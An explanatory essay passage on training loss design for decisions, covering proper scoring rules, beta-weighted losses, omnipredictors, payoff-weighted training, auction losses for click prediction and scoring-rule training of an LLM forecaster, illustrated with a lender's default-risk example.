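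Lee and colleagues then changed the constraints after training. When they swapped the start and the destination on the grid, squared error held up best. The decision-focused methods deteriorated sharply, though PEAR deteriorated least among them. Squared error was also the most robust when they let the portfolio bet on falling prices, which the training problem had forbidden. When they reduced the available space in the packing problem from 0.5 to 0.3 of its original scale, PEAR stayed ahead and squared error deteriorated more.

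This can happen because, by the formula, the constraints determine which errors are irrelevant to the decision, and training on regret does nothing to correct those errors. When the constraints change, some of them start to affect the decision. Training on squared error corrects errors in every direction, so a model trained this way depends less on the problem its owner had in mind.

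## The case for learning probabilities first

An applicant's income, bills and home affect the lender's profit only through the probability of default, q, so the lender should make the same decision for any two applicants with the same q. This holds for any choice with known payoffs. If an action has payoff A when an event happens and B when it doesn't, its expected payoff is qA + (1 − q)B, where q is the probability of the event. Nothing else about the case enters the formula, so someone who knows q can pick the best action.

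Ex post weighting brings in the payoffs only after training. It relies on the fact that, if the probabilities are right, no other way of training can lead to better decisions from the same information.

If the probabilities are slightly wrong, the lender loses only a little. Suppose the network outputs p for an applicant whose true risk is q. The lender makes the wrong decision only if p and q fall on opposite sides of the 10% cutoff. Approving earns 100 − 1,000q dollars on average, so the mistake costs 1,000 × |q − 0.1| dollars. Since the cutoff lies between p and q, that is at most 1,000 × |q − p|. The average loss per applicant is therefore at most 1,000 times the average absolute error, which is at most the square root of the average squared error. The average squared error equals the amount by which the network's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one. An excess of 0.0001,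 for example, limits the average loss to 10 dollars per applicant.

*On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) derives limits like this for many cost tables from a single proper loss. The costs are needed only when someone turns the probability into a decision. The limits are loose, though. A $10 limit is large for a lender whose better model earns $75 per applicant, and halving it requires cutting the excess Brier score to a quarter. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proves that this square-root rate is the best that a broad class of proper losses can guarantee.

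Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated that a model gets the full benefit of learning probabilities first only when some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Ordinary maximum likelihood then finds that setting as the data grow, and the lender can make the best decisions for every ratio of costs by moving the cutoff, without retraining.

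### One model for many users

Payoffs often differ from case to case. Elkan describes a bank that earns 2% of each legitimate card payment it approves and loses the whole amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars in annoyance. For a payment of x dollars, the expected payoffs of refusing and approving are equal when the chance of fraud is

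(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

So the bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a 100-dollar payment above 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment above 3.8%. One network that estimates the chance of fraud is enough for all these amounts. If the bank later decides that an annoyed customer costs 50 dollars, it can change the formula without retraining the network.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives medical examples. The same estimated probability that someone has an infectious disease may inform whether they should go for a stroll or go to work in a nursing home, where a false negative is much worse. Doctors may also later develop treatments whose risks nobody could have included in the loss function during training.

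A network trained with the lender's weight of 9 is less convenient to share. Suppose a second lender earns 100 dollars on a good loan but loses only 300 on a bad one, so its break-even probability is 25%. The second lender can still use the network if it knows the weight. The formula for the best weighted output turns 25% into 0.75, so it should refuse applicants whose output is above 0.75. But this works only if the network has reached its best outputs.

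In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and Gopalan and colleagues asked how much of the argument survives without them. They start from a set of decision rules, C, and a family of loss functions. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that satisfies

average loss of the predictor ≤ average loss of the best rule in C + ε

for every loss function in the family, where ε is a small allowance. The best rule in C can differ from one loss to the next. For each loss, the user converts the predictor's outputs into actions, essentially as if they were true probabilities.

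"Omnipredictors" shows how to train a single predictor whose outputs can be used to do nearly as well as the best rule in a class C, for any convex loss function that meets some mild conditions. The loss can be chosen after training. The method aims for multicalibration instead of minimizing a particular loss. Multicalibration means that among cases with the same output, no rule in C has more than a tiny correlation with the outcome.

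The lender's home-ownership model fails this test. It outputs 9.8% for all 500 applicants without a home. Only one homeowner defaults, so at least 14 of the 15 defaulters who missed a bill are among those 500. Within that group, applicants who missed a bill default at a rate of at least 14%, and the rest at a rate below 9%. A multicalibrated model would have to give these two sets of applicants different probabilities, which requires using both home ownership and missed bills.

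An omnipredictor therefore usually has to be more complex than the rules it competes with. The guarantee also has a gap that matters to lenders. If C contains credit scores, the guarantee doesn't automatically cover approval rules that apply a cutoff to those scores, so those rules have to be in C from the start. Researchers have since looked for less demanding ways to get the same guarantee, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes one that needs only two weaker conditions, ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy.

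### Learning and choosing

This shows that payoffs can wait until after training, and Elkan thought that bringing them in earlier would make little difference. Some methods learn a separate description of each class and combine the descriptions using each class's share of the data. If the lender rebalances its data by copying each defaulter nine times, the description of a defaulter stays the same and only the share changes. Decision trees sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. Elkan proved that one standard method for choosing these questions picks the same ones after the data are rebalanced. He recommended learning from the data as they are and computing the decisions afterwards.

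Autor and colleagues go further and argue that payoff weights can make a network learn less. Their theory draws on economists' work on paying human forecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert forecasting a coin of unknown bias, who can flip it first at a cost. Any proper scoring rule gives the expert an incentive to report honestly, but some rules give a stronger incentive to become well informed by flipping the coin more times.

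A network isn't paid, but Autor and colleagues apply the same division. A classifier has to learn about the case, which means working out how likely each class is, and then it has to choose an output. Let P be the network's output for the positive class, and let Q be the actual share of positives among all cases that get that output. Then for any loss function ℓ,

average of ℓ(P, outcome) = average of [Q × ℓ(P, 1) + (1 − Q) × ℓ(P, 0)].

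Q measures what the network has learned, and P is what it outputs. Suppose the lender's network outputs 40% for 150 applicants, of whom 26.7% default, and 5% for another 850, of whom 1.2% default. Its average cross-entropy is 0.166. Outputting 26.7% and 1.2% instead would lower that to 0.141 without any new information about individual applicants. To lower it further, the network would have to better separate applicants who default from those who repay.

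Payoffs enter by changing the loss. Autor and colleagues' utility-weighted loss adds up the loss the network would incur if each possible answer were the truth, and weights each term by what that answer would pay given what actually happened. If U(a) is the expected payoff of answer a, given the true probabilities, the best output for a is

U(a) / (sum of U over all answers).

Averaging the weighted loss over the possible outcomes multiplies each answer's loss by its expected payoff, U(a). The result is an ordinary proper loss with expected payoffs in place of probabilities. It is lowest when the outputs equal the expected payoffs scaled to add up to 1, so the answer with the largest output is always the one with the highest expected payoff.

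The formula covers cases that class weights can't, such as when confusing two diseases does little harm because they need the same treatment. The payoffs can't be negative, so the lender has to add 900 dollars to each of them. Approving then pays 1,000 dollars if the borrower repays and nothing on a default, and refusing pays 900 either way. The best output for "refuse" is 900 / (1,900 − 1,000q), which is 0.5 at the 10% cutoff, as it should be. But at a 30% risk it is only 0.56, whereas a weight of 9 on defaults gives 0.79. The two versions lead to the same decisions but train the network on different losses.

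### A weight of 99 to 1

In Autor and colleagues' main example, missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability is 1%, and the lender's formula for the best weighted output applies with 99 in place of 9:

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

For an X-ray with a 30% chance of pneumonia, this gives 0.977, and for one with a 60% chance it gives 0.993. Evidence that doubles the probability barely changes the output, so learning to detect that evidence barely lowers the loss.

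Weighting the classes heavily can shrink the drop in loss that a network gets from learning to tell cases apart. Suppose half the X-rays in a group have a 30% chance of being positive and half have a 60% chance. A network that can't tell them apart does best by treating them all as 45%. With ordinary cross-entropy, learning to tell them apart lowers the average loss by 0.046, from 0.688 to 0.642. If the classes are weighted 99 to 1, using weights of 1.98 and 0.02 so that they add up to 2 like the ordinary weights, the loss drops by only 0.002, about 1/22 as much.

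Autor and colleagues express this with the slope of the lowest loss the network can reach at each probability. If the weights are w₁ for pneumonia and w₀ for its absence, the slope at q is

−w₁ log p + w₀ log(1 − p),

where p is the best weighted output. A larger w₁ affects the slope in two ways. It multiplies log p, which makes evidence about pneumonia count for more, but it also pushes p toward 1, where log p is close to zero. At 99 to 1 the second effect wins over most of the range. In the extreme case, where only pneumonia has any weight, the network can output 1 for every X-ray and reach a loss of zero without learning anything.

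The slope alone doesn't give the value of learning. Better knowledge can't change the share of patients who are ill, so it raises some probabilities and lowers others by amounts that balance out, and a constant slope would add up to nothing. What matters is how fast the slope changes. Differentiating the formula again shows that weighting multiplies the value of telling slightly different cases apart by

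w₁w₀ / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With the weights 1.98 and 0.02, this gives:

| True chance of pneumonia | Best weighted output | Value of telling similar cases apart, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.50 | the same |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.18 times |
| 30% | 0.977 | 0.07 times |
| 60% | 0.993 | 0.03 times |

Whenever the weights add up to 2, the value is unchanged at the break-even probability, higher below it and lower above it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge the exception, noting that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities and that weighted training could conceivably be better where the early learning is very easy.

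With more than two classes, weighting also affects the classes it doesn't favor. If pneumonia has a weight of 99 and every other disease a weight of 1, telling two of the other diseases apart counts for very little in training.

Multiplying all the weights by 100 doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who made the loss 100 times larger would normally reduce the learning rate by the same factor to keep training stable, and the resulting network would be the same. So the weights matter because they change how much some distinctions count relative to others.

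The two jobs also describe only the network's behavior. Autor and colleagues say that it acts "as if" it first formed a probability and then adjusted it. The theory does not require the network to contain the unadjusted probability anywhere.

### Testing the argument

A weight milder than the extreme 99 to 1 can have the opposite effect. Suppose the lender's network learns to separate the 150 applicants with a 26.7% risk from the 850 with a 1.2% risk. This removes 29% of the loss that remains when everyone gets the same output under ordinary cross-entropy, and 37% under the loss with the lender's weight of 9. Most of these applicants are far below the 10% cutoff, where weighting makes distinctions count for more. So the theory doesn't imply that weighting always discourages learning. Its effect depends on the size of the weight and on which probabilities are common.

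Training on payoffs is also closer to learning probabilities than it first seems. Suppose the lender trains with a weight of 9 and then converts every output back into a probability with the known formula. The combined procedure is a proper loss, because the output that converts back to the true probability has the lowest expected penalty. Weighted and unweighted training are therefore two proper losses that differ in which distinctions they stress. Economists apply the same reasoning to human forecasters. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to gather information, and finds that limiting the search to proper rules doesn't weaken that incentive.

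It isn't obvious that plain cross-entropy is the best of these losses. Autor and colleagues leave that question aside. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that when there is a limit on what a human forecaster can be paid, the squared-error and logarithmic rules are each best in different settings.

The theory also has to explain why weighted training would ever do worse on the weighted loss. If training always found the best available way to sort X-rays for a given loss, a network trained on a different loss could never do better on the first one. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) test this in *Modeling Machine Learning*. Let G(m, n) be the lowest value of loss m that anyone can reach using what a network learned from training on loss n. Under that assumption, G(m, m) can't be greater than G(m, n) for any n. Their pneumonia network violated this condition, because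 the losses with high weights were lower when the network had trained with a lower weight.

They therefore considered a looser model, in which each way of learning has a hidden cost K and training minimizes the loss plus that cost:

G(m, m) + K(m) ≤ G(m, n) + K(n).

The hidden costs can explain only some results. With two losses, adding the two inequalities cancels the K terms and leaves G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≤ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1), so swapping what the two networks learned must not lower the total. The pneumonia network was consistent with this model. The costs stand for whatever in training favors some solutions over others, such as the tendency of gradient descent to settle on simpler ones, and need not involve computing time. On this view, if a distinction lowers a loss only slightly, training may not find it.

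That account is reasonable for a network that could have learned more than it did, but it is much less informative about a model too small to learn the true probabilities. Dmochowski and colleagues showed that the best decision rule for such a model changes with the costs, so moving the cutoff on an ordinary model is not enough. They generally prefer weighted training. They also cite work by Elliott and Lieli on a profit-maximizing lender, whose model only has to put each applicant on the right side of the cutoff.

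The main objection to learning probabilities first is that a limited model uses some of its capacity on cases far from any decision threshold. The X-rays with a 30% or a 60% chance of pneumonia are both far above the 1% break-even point, so a hospital that weighs errors 99 to 1 treats them the same and gains nothing from telling them apart. But in a group where half the patients have a 0.5% chance and half have a 1.5% chance, telling the two halves apart changes what the hospital should do and saves the equivalent of one false alarm for every four patients. Ordinary cross-entropy falls by only 0.0013 when the network learns this distinction, a thirty-fifth of the drop from separating 30% from 60%. With the 99-to-1 weights, separating 30% from 60% lowers the loss only 1.5 times as much as separating 0.5% from 1.5%.

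Seen this way, the lost incentive that Autor and colleagues describe is often an incentive to learn something that this particular hospital doesn't need. Learning it may still be useful, for two reasons. First, a large network may have room for both distinctions, and whatever it learns about telling 30% from 60%, such as how to read a faint shadow, may also help it tell 0.5% from 1.5%. Their experiments with X-rays and photographs are consistent with this, since ordinary training followed by ex post weighting generally matched or beat weighted training. Second, another hospital, with a 40% cutoff for a riskier treatment, would need the distinction that the first hospital ignores.

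The argument also assumes that the user knows the payoffs. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* covers the common situation where the cost of a mistake varies from case to case and must also be estimated. The lender might not know how much it will lose on a particular default, and it can learn this only from loans that have already defaulted, most of which went to risky borrowers. If risky borrowers also tend to leave larger debts, an estimate based on them will be too high for a safe applicant, even if the default probabilities are perfect.

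The probabilities may also be poor. *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* calls estimating them first one of the most efficient ways to handle unequal costs, but adds that many algorithms have produced inaccurate estimates. The theory of Autor and colleagues also covers only choices among a fixed set of classes, not decisions that affect later ones or data that change after training.

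## The case for losses that are most exacting near the decision

A lender can also choose a loss that penalizes errors most heavily near its 10% break-even point while keeping the loss proper, so that the true probability is still the best output. A network with limited capacity then reduces its loss more by distinguishing a 7% risk from a 13% risk than by distinguishing 40% from 60%. This is possible because every proper loss is a weighted average of the losses from decisions made at different break-even points, and the lender can put most of the weight near 10%.

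### A proper loss as an average over break-even points

Here, the lender "acts" when it refuses a loan. Acting wrongly costs it 100 dollars, and failing to act costs it 900. Dividing both costs by their sum gives 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.1 is also the break-even probability. In general, if acting wrongly costs c and failing to act costs 1 − c, the break-even probability is c, so someone with a forecast of p acts if p is greater than c.

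A forecast's total loss is the sum of its losses over every c from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the forecaster failed to act at every c above p and loses 1 − c each time. If it doesn't, the forecaster acted wrongly at every c below p and loses c each time.

Event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

Event doesn't happen: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2

Suppose a lender approves a loan when the forecast probability of default, p, is below a break-even point c. Approving a loan that defaults costs 1 − c, and rejecting one that would have been repaid costs c. Averaged evenly over all break-even points from 0 to 1, the loss is (1 − p)²/2 if the loan defaults and p²/2 if it would have been repaid. Doubling these gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. A forecast of 30% for a loan that defaults scores 0.49 because it would have led to an approval at every break-even point above 30%.

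The Brier score counts all break-even points equally, but a loss can instead weight them by a function w(c). Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that any such weighting gives a proper loss, because the true probability has the lowest expected cost at each c and therefore the lowest weighted total. Essentially every proper loss has this form, a result they credit to earlier statisticians. Cross-entropy has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). If the event happens, a forecast of p costs 1 − c at each c above p. Multiplying by the weight leaves 1/c, and the integral of 1/c from p to 1 is −log p.

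Errors have a simple price under this formula. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss exceeds the best possible by

∫ |q − c| w(c) dc, taken over the values of c between p and q.

An error adds to the expected loss only at the break-even points it crosses. A small error adds about ½ w(q)(p − q)², so w(q) determines how heavily the loss penalizes small errors near q. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that cross-entropy's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it can rank the same forecasters differently from the Brier score. In the lender's case, cross-entropy penalizes a small error at 1% nine times as heavily as an error of the same size at 10%, although the lender would approve the 1% applicant either way.

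### Beta losses

Buja and colleagues proposed a family of weight functions with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

w(c) ∝ c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 0 gives cross-entropy, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score. Large values concentrate the weight in a narrow peak. The average of the weight is at α/(α + β), and when both α and β are above 1, the peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). They call the choice of weight "tailoring" and suggest placing either the average or the peak at the break-even point.

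With α = 2 and β = 8, the weight is 72c(1 − c)⁷. Its peak is at 12.5%, close to the lender's 10%, although its average is at 20%. Nearly half of the weight is between 5% and 20%. This table shows the price of a small error at various true probabilities, as a multiple of the price at 10%:

| True probability | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Beta(2,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
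| 30% | 0.43 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 1 | 0.08 |

The lender's weight of 9, by contrast, stresses every risk below 10%, and most of all those near zero.

We can test beta losses on the lender that can use only one fact about each applicant. Home ownership gives better forecasts, but the lender earns 5,000 dollars more by using the missed bill. The table shows how much each fact lowers the average loss, compared with forecasting 5% for everyone. The amounts are comparable only within a row.

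| Loss | Drop from home ownership | Drop from missed bill | Fact chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0310 | 0.0083 | Home |
| Brier score | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | Home |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.0028 | 0.0017 | Home |
| Beta(20,180) | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | Missed bill |

Beta(2,8) narrows the gap but still leads to the wrong choice because its weight is too broad. It rewards separating a 0.2% risk from a 9.8% risk at break-even points the lender doesn't have. Beta(20,180), with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points, picks the profitable fact.

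A narrow peak makes training harder, because the loss starts to resemble the lender's profit, which is flat almost everywhere. Suppose a network gives a 0.1% probability of default to a borrower who defaults. Cross-entropy has a slope of about 1 with respect to the raw score that the network converts into a probability, so training corrects the error strongly. Under Beta(2,8) the slope is about 0.00007. Buja and colleagues show that, with the usual conversion, the loss is convex in the raw score only if α and β are both between −1 and 0, which excludes the Brier score. They argue that tailored fits can still be stable if the model doesn't overfit. Losing convexity matters less for neural networks, because their training problem isn't convex in the parameters under cross-entropy either.

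Buja and colleagues expected tailoring to help most with simple models that can't fit the true probabilities everywhere. One of their tests used an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti, in which the probability rises around a corner of a square like a spiral staircase. The lines where the probability equals 30% and 50% are both straight, but they point in different directions. Ordinary logistic regression draws them parallel and gets the 30% line wrong. With a beta weight centered on 30%, the same kind of model came close to the true 30% line.

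They also predicted diabetes from the medical records of 724 people, using a beta weight centered on 90%. They split the data at random 400 times, and used half the splits for ordinary logistic regression and half for the tailored version. The tailored model had significantly lower costs at a break-even point of 95%, a borderline advantage at 90%, and slightly higher costs at 50%. All the splits reuse the same 724 people, so the test can't show how well the advantage carries over to other patients.

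Lenders may also be unsure of their break-even point. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 20%. The average cost of acting on a wrong forecast is then at most a fixed multiple of the forecast's excess loss. That multiple is the largest ratio of the break-even point's probability density to the loss's weight w(c). If each loss has a total weight of 1, the multiple is 6.7 for the Brier score and 2.7 for Beta(2,8). *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) considers a designer who can't choose between several plausible distributions of break-even points. It keeps a minimum weight everywhere and allocates a fixed amount of extra weight to make the worst-case multiple as small as possible.

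For a single known break-even point, no fixed multiple of the excess loss can bound the payoff lost to wrong decisions unless the weight at that point is infinite. Suppose the break-even point is 10%, the true risk is a small distance d from it, and the forecast is just across the line. The mistake lowers the expected payoff by d, but the excess loss is only about ½ w(0.1)d². The ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as d shrinks.

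### Five scoring rules for one language model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper loss matters when training a large language model. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 2026. The model saw summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, when the outcomes were not yet known. They trained on 7,076 questions and held out 965, of which 28.5% resolved to yes.

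In each of 200 training steps, the model received 32 questions and wrote eight answers to each question, each ending with a probability. A scoring rule compared each probability with the outcome, and training made the answers that scored above the average for their group of eight more likely. The method used the raw difference from the average. The usual version of the algorithm also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which would have distorted the scoring rules.

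They trained five versions of the model that differed only in the scoring rule: the logarithmic rule (cross-entropy with the sign reversed), the Brier score, Beta(2,8), Beta(8,8) and the spherical score. Beta(8,8) concentrates on probabilities near 50%. The spherical score is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. Each trained model then answered every held-out question five times.

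In the table, log and Beta(2,8) scores are better when closer to zero, and lower is better for the Brier score and calibration error. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Beta(2,8) score | Calibration error | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
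| Logarithmic | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | −0.0993 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | −0.0996 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | −0.1017 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | −0.1003 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | −0.1093 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | −0.1067 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

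All five rules improved the Brier score significantly, but the gaps between the best four are too small to rank them. The main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions with three random seeds each, the logarithmic version's Brier scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 and the Brier version's from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The logarithmic version had the better average, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reversed the order in the table.

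One difference persisted across the seeds. In a statistical breakdown of the errors, more of the Brier version's improvement came from extracting relevant information, and more of the logarithmic version's came from reducing bias and random variation between forecasts.

The version trained with the Beta(2,8) rule did not beat the one trained with the logarithmic rule overall, even though Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and most of the questions resolved to no. On its own score, it came first with a single answer per question but third with either the pooled five answers or their median. The Beta(8,8) rule counts a small error at 50% about 1,300 times as much as one at 10%. The version trained with it had the worst Beta(8,8) score of any trained version, and its Beta(2,8) score was worse than the original model's.

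The experiment leaves the lender's question mostly open. The Beta(2,8) score averages over many break-even points and gives more weight to low ones, but Turtel and colleagues did not measure the cost of decisions at any single point, such as 10%. They also used the same training settings for every rule. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 20% to 40% improves the logarithmic score by 0.69 and the Beta(2,8) score by 0.26, so the same settings may suit one rule better than another. The amount of computation also differed, since the longest answers averaged about seven times the length of the shortest.

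For numerical stability, they also treated every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, and every one above 99.9% as 99.9%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance therefore gets the same score for reporting 0%. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a worse version, in which only the probability of the actual outcome has a floor, so this forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting 0% than by reporting 0.05%. Neither version matters to a lender with a 10% cutoff, but both could matter when forecasting rare disasters.

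### Losses derived from an auction

In online advertising, the weights come from data. Advertisers often bid an amount per click, while the auction sells a single showing of an ad. The auctioneer therefore multiplies each bid b by the predicted click probability p to get an effective bid of bp.

In *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, Hummel and McAfee (2017) calculate the cost of a wrong prediction. Suppose an advertiser bids b per click, the ad's predicted click-through rate is p, its true rate is q, and the highest rival bid for the showing is A. The ad should win if its true value bq is greater than A, but it wins if bp is greater than A. The auction therefore picks the wrong winner only if A lies between bp and bq, and the error costs |bq − A|.

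This is the lender's problem with A/b as the break-even point. Averaging over rival bids gives the formula above for the excess loss, with the weight w(c) proportional to how often rivals bid close to bc. If rival bids are equally likely to take any value, the loss is the Brier score. In practice, most rival bids cluster around small amounts. If an advertiser bids 1 dollar per click and nearly all rivals bid less than 2 cents per showing, predicting a click probability of 2% or 3% makes little difference, because the ad wins almost every time. Cross-entropy and the Brier score penalize large errors much more than small ones, whereas this loss levels off as the error grows.

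Hummel and McAfee derived the loss from economic efficiency, meaning the total value of the ads shown, and they warn against using the auctioneer's revenue. In these auctions the winner pays an amount set by the runner-up, so the auctioneer can raise revenue by overstating the click probability of an ad that will probably lose. A loss that includes revenue favors such distortions, so predicting the true probability may no longer minimize the loss.

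The gains from the efficiency-based loss were tiny. Hummel and McAfee simulated models that had unlimited training data but left out some relevant facts, and compared cross-entropy with a version of their loss adjusted to make it easier to optimize. In their most realistic setting, predictions were off by about a third on average, and the new loss raised efficiency by 0.013%. Even with errors above 100%, the gain never exceeded 0.14%. In a live test on Google's AdSense, the measured change was 0.03%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so it was indistinguishable from zero.

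They explain that the new loss changed predictions by about 10%. Even if it had improved every prediction by that much, the winner would have changed in only about 10% of auctions. The gain in each of those would have been about 5%, or about 0.5% across all auctions. The real gain is much smaller because the loss improves some predictions by making others worse.

Vasile, Lefortier and Chapelle (2016), in *Cost-sensitive Learning for Utility Optimization in Online Advertising Auctions*, report a larger effect. They ran their experiments at Criteo, which bids for ad space on behalf of advertisers who pay per sale. A sale can be anything from a song download to a hotel booking, so its value varies. They show that when sales are rare and the top rival bid is close to one's own, the slope of the auction loss is roughly the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by the value of a sale, so they weighted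 each example by that value.

Unlike the lender's weight of 9, this weight multiplies the loss by the same number whether or not the sale happens, so the true probability is still the best output for each ad. The weight only affects which ads a limited model fits best. In one example, a model has to make the same prediction for two advertisers, one with a sale rate of 0.1% and a sale value of 50, the other with a rate of 1% and a value of 5. The most profitable single prediction is 0.1%. Cross-entropy gives 0.55%, and the weighted version gives 0.18%.

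In a live test on more than a billion ad displays, the weighted loss raised the return on investment by 2%, although Vasile and colleagues give no margin of error. The savings came especially from campaigns with valuable but infrequent sales. Hummel and McAfee gave every bid the same value in their simulations, while the live test used a version of the loss that ignores individual bids. The two results are consistent if most of the benefit comes from differences in value between cases, and little from reshaping the loss around each break-even point.

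Auction-based losses can be useful for evaluation even if they add little in training. In *Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions*, Chapelle found that a measure of this kind predicted the results of live tests better than standard measures did. But ranking ads correctly isn't always enough. *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (2023) trains a model to put the most valuable ads first, but notes that auctioneers still need the true click rates because prices also depend on the predicted ones.

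### Adding a payoff term

Some decisions don't reduce to a single cutoff. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) points out that the usual weighted scores for forecasts of a quantity use a fixed weight that depends only on the outcome, but the payoff of a decision also depends on the action. One response is to add a payoff term to a proper loss.

The sum is still proper if the added term is the cost of the best action given the forecast, because the true probability minimizes that cost on average and the sum of two proper losses is proper. For the lender, this term is the cost of its decisions at the 10% cutoff. Gradient descent can't use that cost, so practitioners tend to use a smooth stand-in, which usually makes the sum improper.

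James, Leung and Prokhorov (2023), in *Bi-objective Cost-sensitive Machine Learning*, built a mixed objective of this kind to predict whether stock indices would rise. They added cross-entropy to an "average expected cost", which averages (1 − p) times the cost of a missed rise when the index rises and p times the cost of a false alarm when it falls, where p is the predicted probability of a rise. The costs were option prices, because an investor who buys an option on a rise loses its price if the index doesn't rise.

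For the lender, the expected loss with a weight of k on the cost term is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + k × [0.9q(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − q)p].

The cost term is what the lender would pay if it refused each applicant at random with probability p. On its own it is lowest at an output of 0 or 1. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

p − q = k × p(1 − p) × (q − 0.1).

The best output equals the true risk only at the break-even point, and everywhere else the cost term pushes it away from 10%:

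| True risk | Best output, k = 1 | Best output, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.8% |
| 50% | 59.6% | 80.9% |

A lender that applies a 10% cutoff to the outputs still makes the right decisions, but it can no longer read the outputs as probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.5, its decisions are wrong too, because an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 42% if k is 1 and 28% if k is 5. That risk approaches 10% only as the cost term overwhelms the cross-entropy.

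James and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for all their models. Their mixed objective gave a higher Sharpe ratio after trading costs than cross-entropy alone, and it tended to do better than the cost term alone. But the cost term and the cutoff both affected the decisions, and a cost-based cutoff on the model trained with cross-entropy alone might have achieved the same gain. A lender that wants to emphasize probabilities around 10% without this distortion can add a narrow beta loss to cross-entropy, because both losses are proper and cross-entropy still corrects errors far from 10%.

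## Whether payoff weights change what a large network learns

Weights on errors clearly affect a model that can't avoid making some. A straight line through curved data must miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. But a large neural network may have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. If it puts every past default and every repaid loan on the right side of its cutoff, there is no trade-off between training errors for the lender's weight of 9 to affect.

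Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much weights matter to networks like this. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. They tried 17 weightings, from counting a cat 256 times as much as a dog to the reverse, and trained nine networks on each from different random starting parameters. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

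Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. This effect shrank, and by the end most weightings gave about the same share of dogs as no weights at all. The weightings also tended to agree on individual pictures, with an average of 82% giving a test picture the same label. The average was 78% among networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which smooths out randomness. Even so, a very large change in the weights seems to have mattered little more than a new random start.

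The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Unlike pictures of cats and dogs, loan applications don't have clear right answers, because one of two similar applicants may repay and the other default. In the closest test to lending, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

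### Why the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton drew on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example on either side. That boundary depends only on where the examples are, so copying an example nine times doesn't move it.

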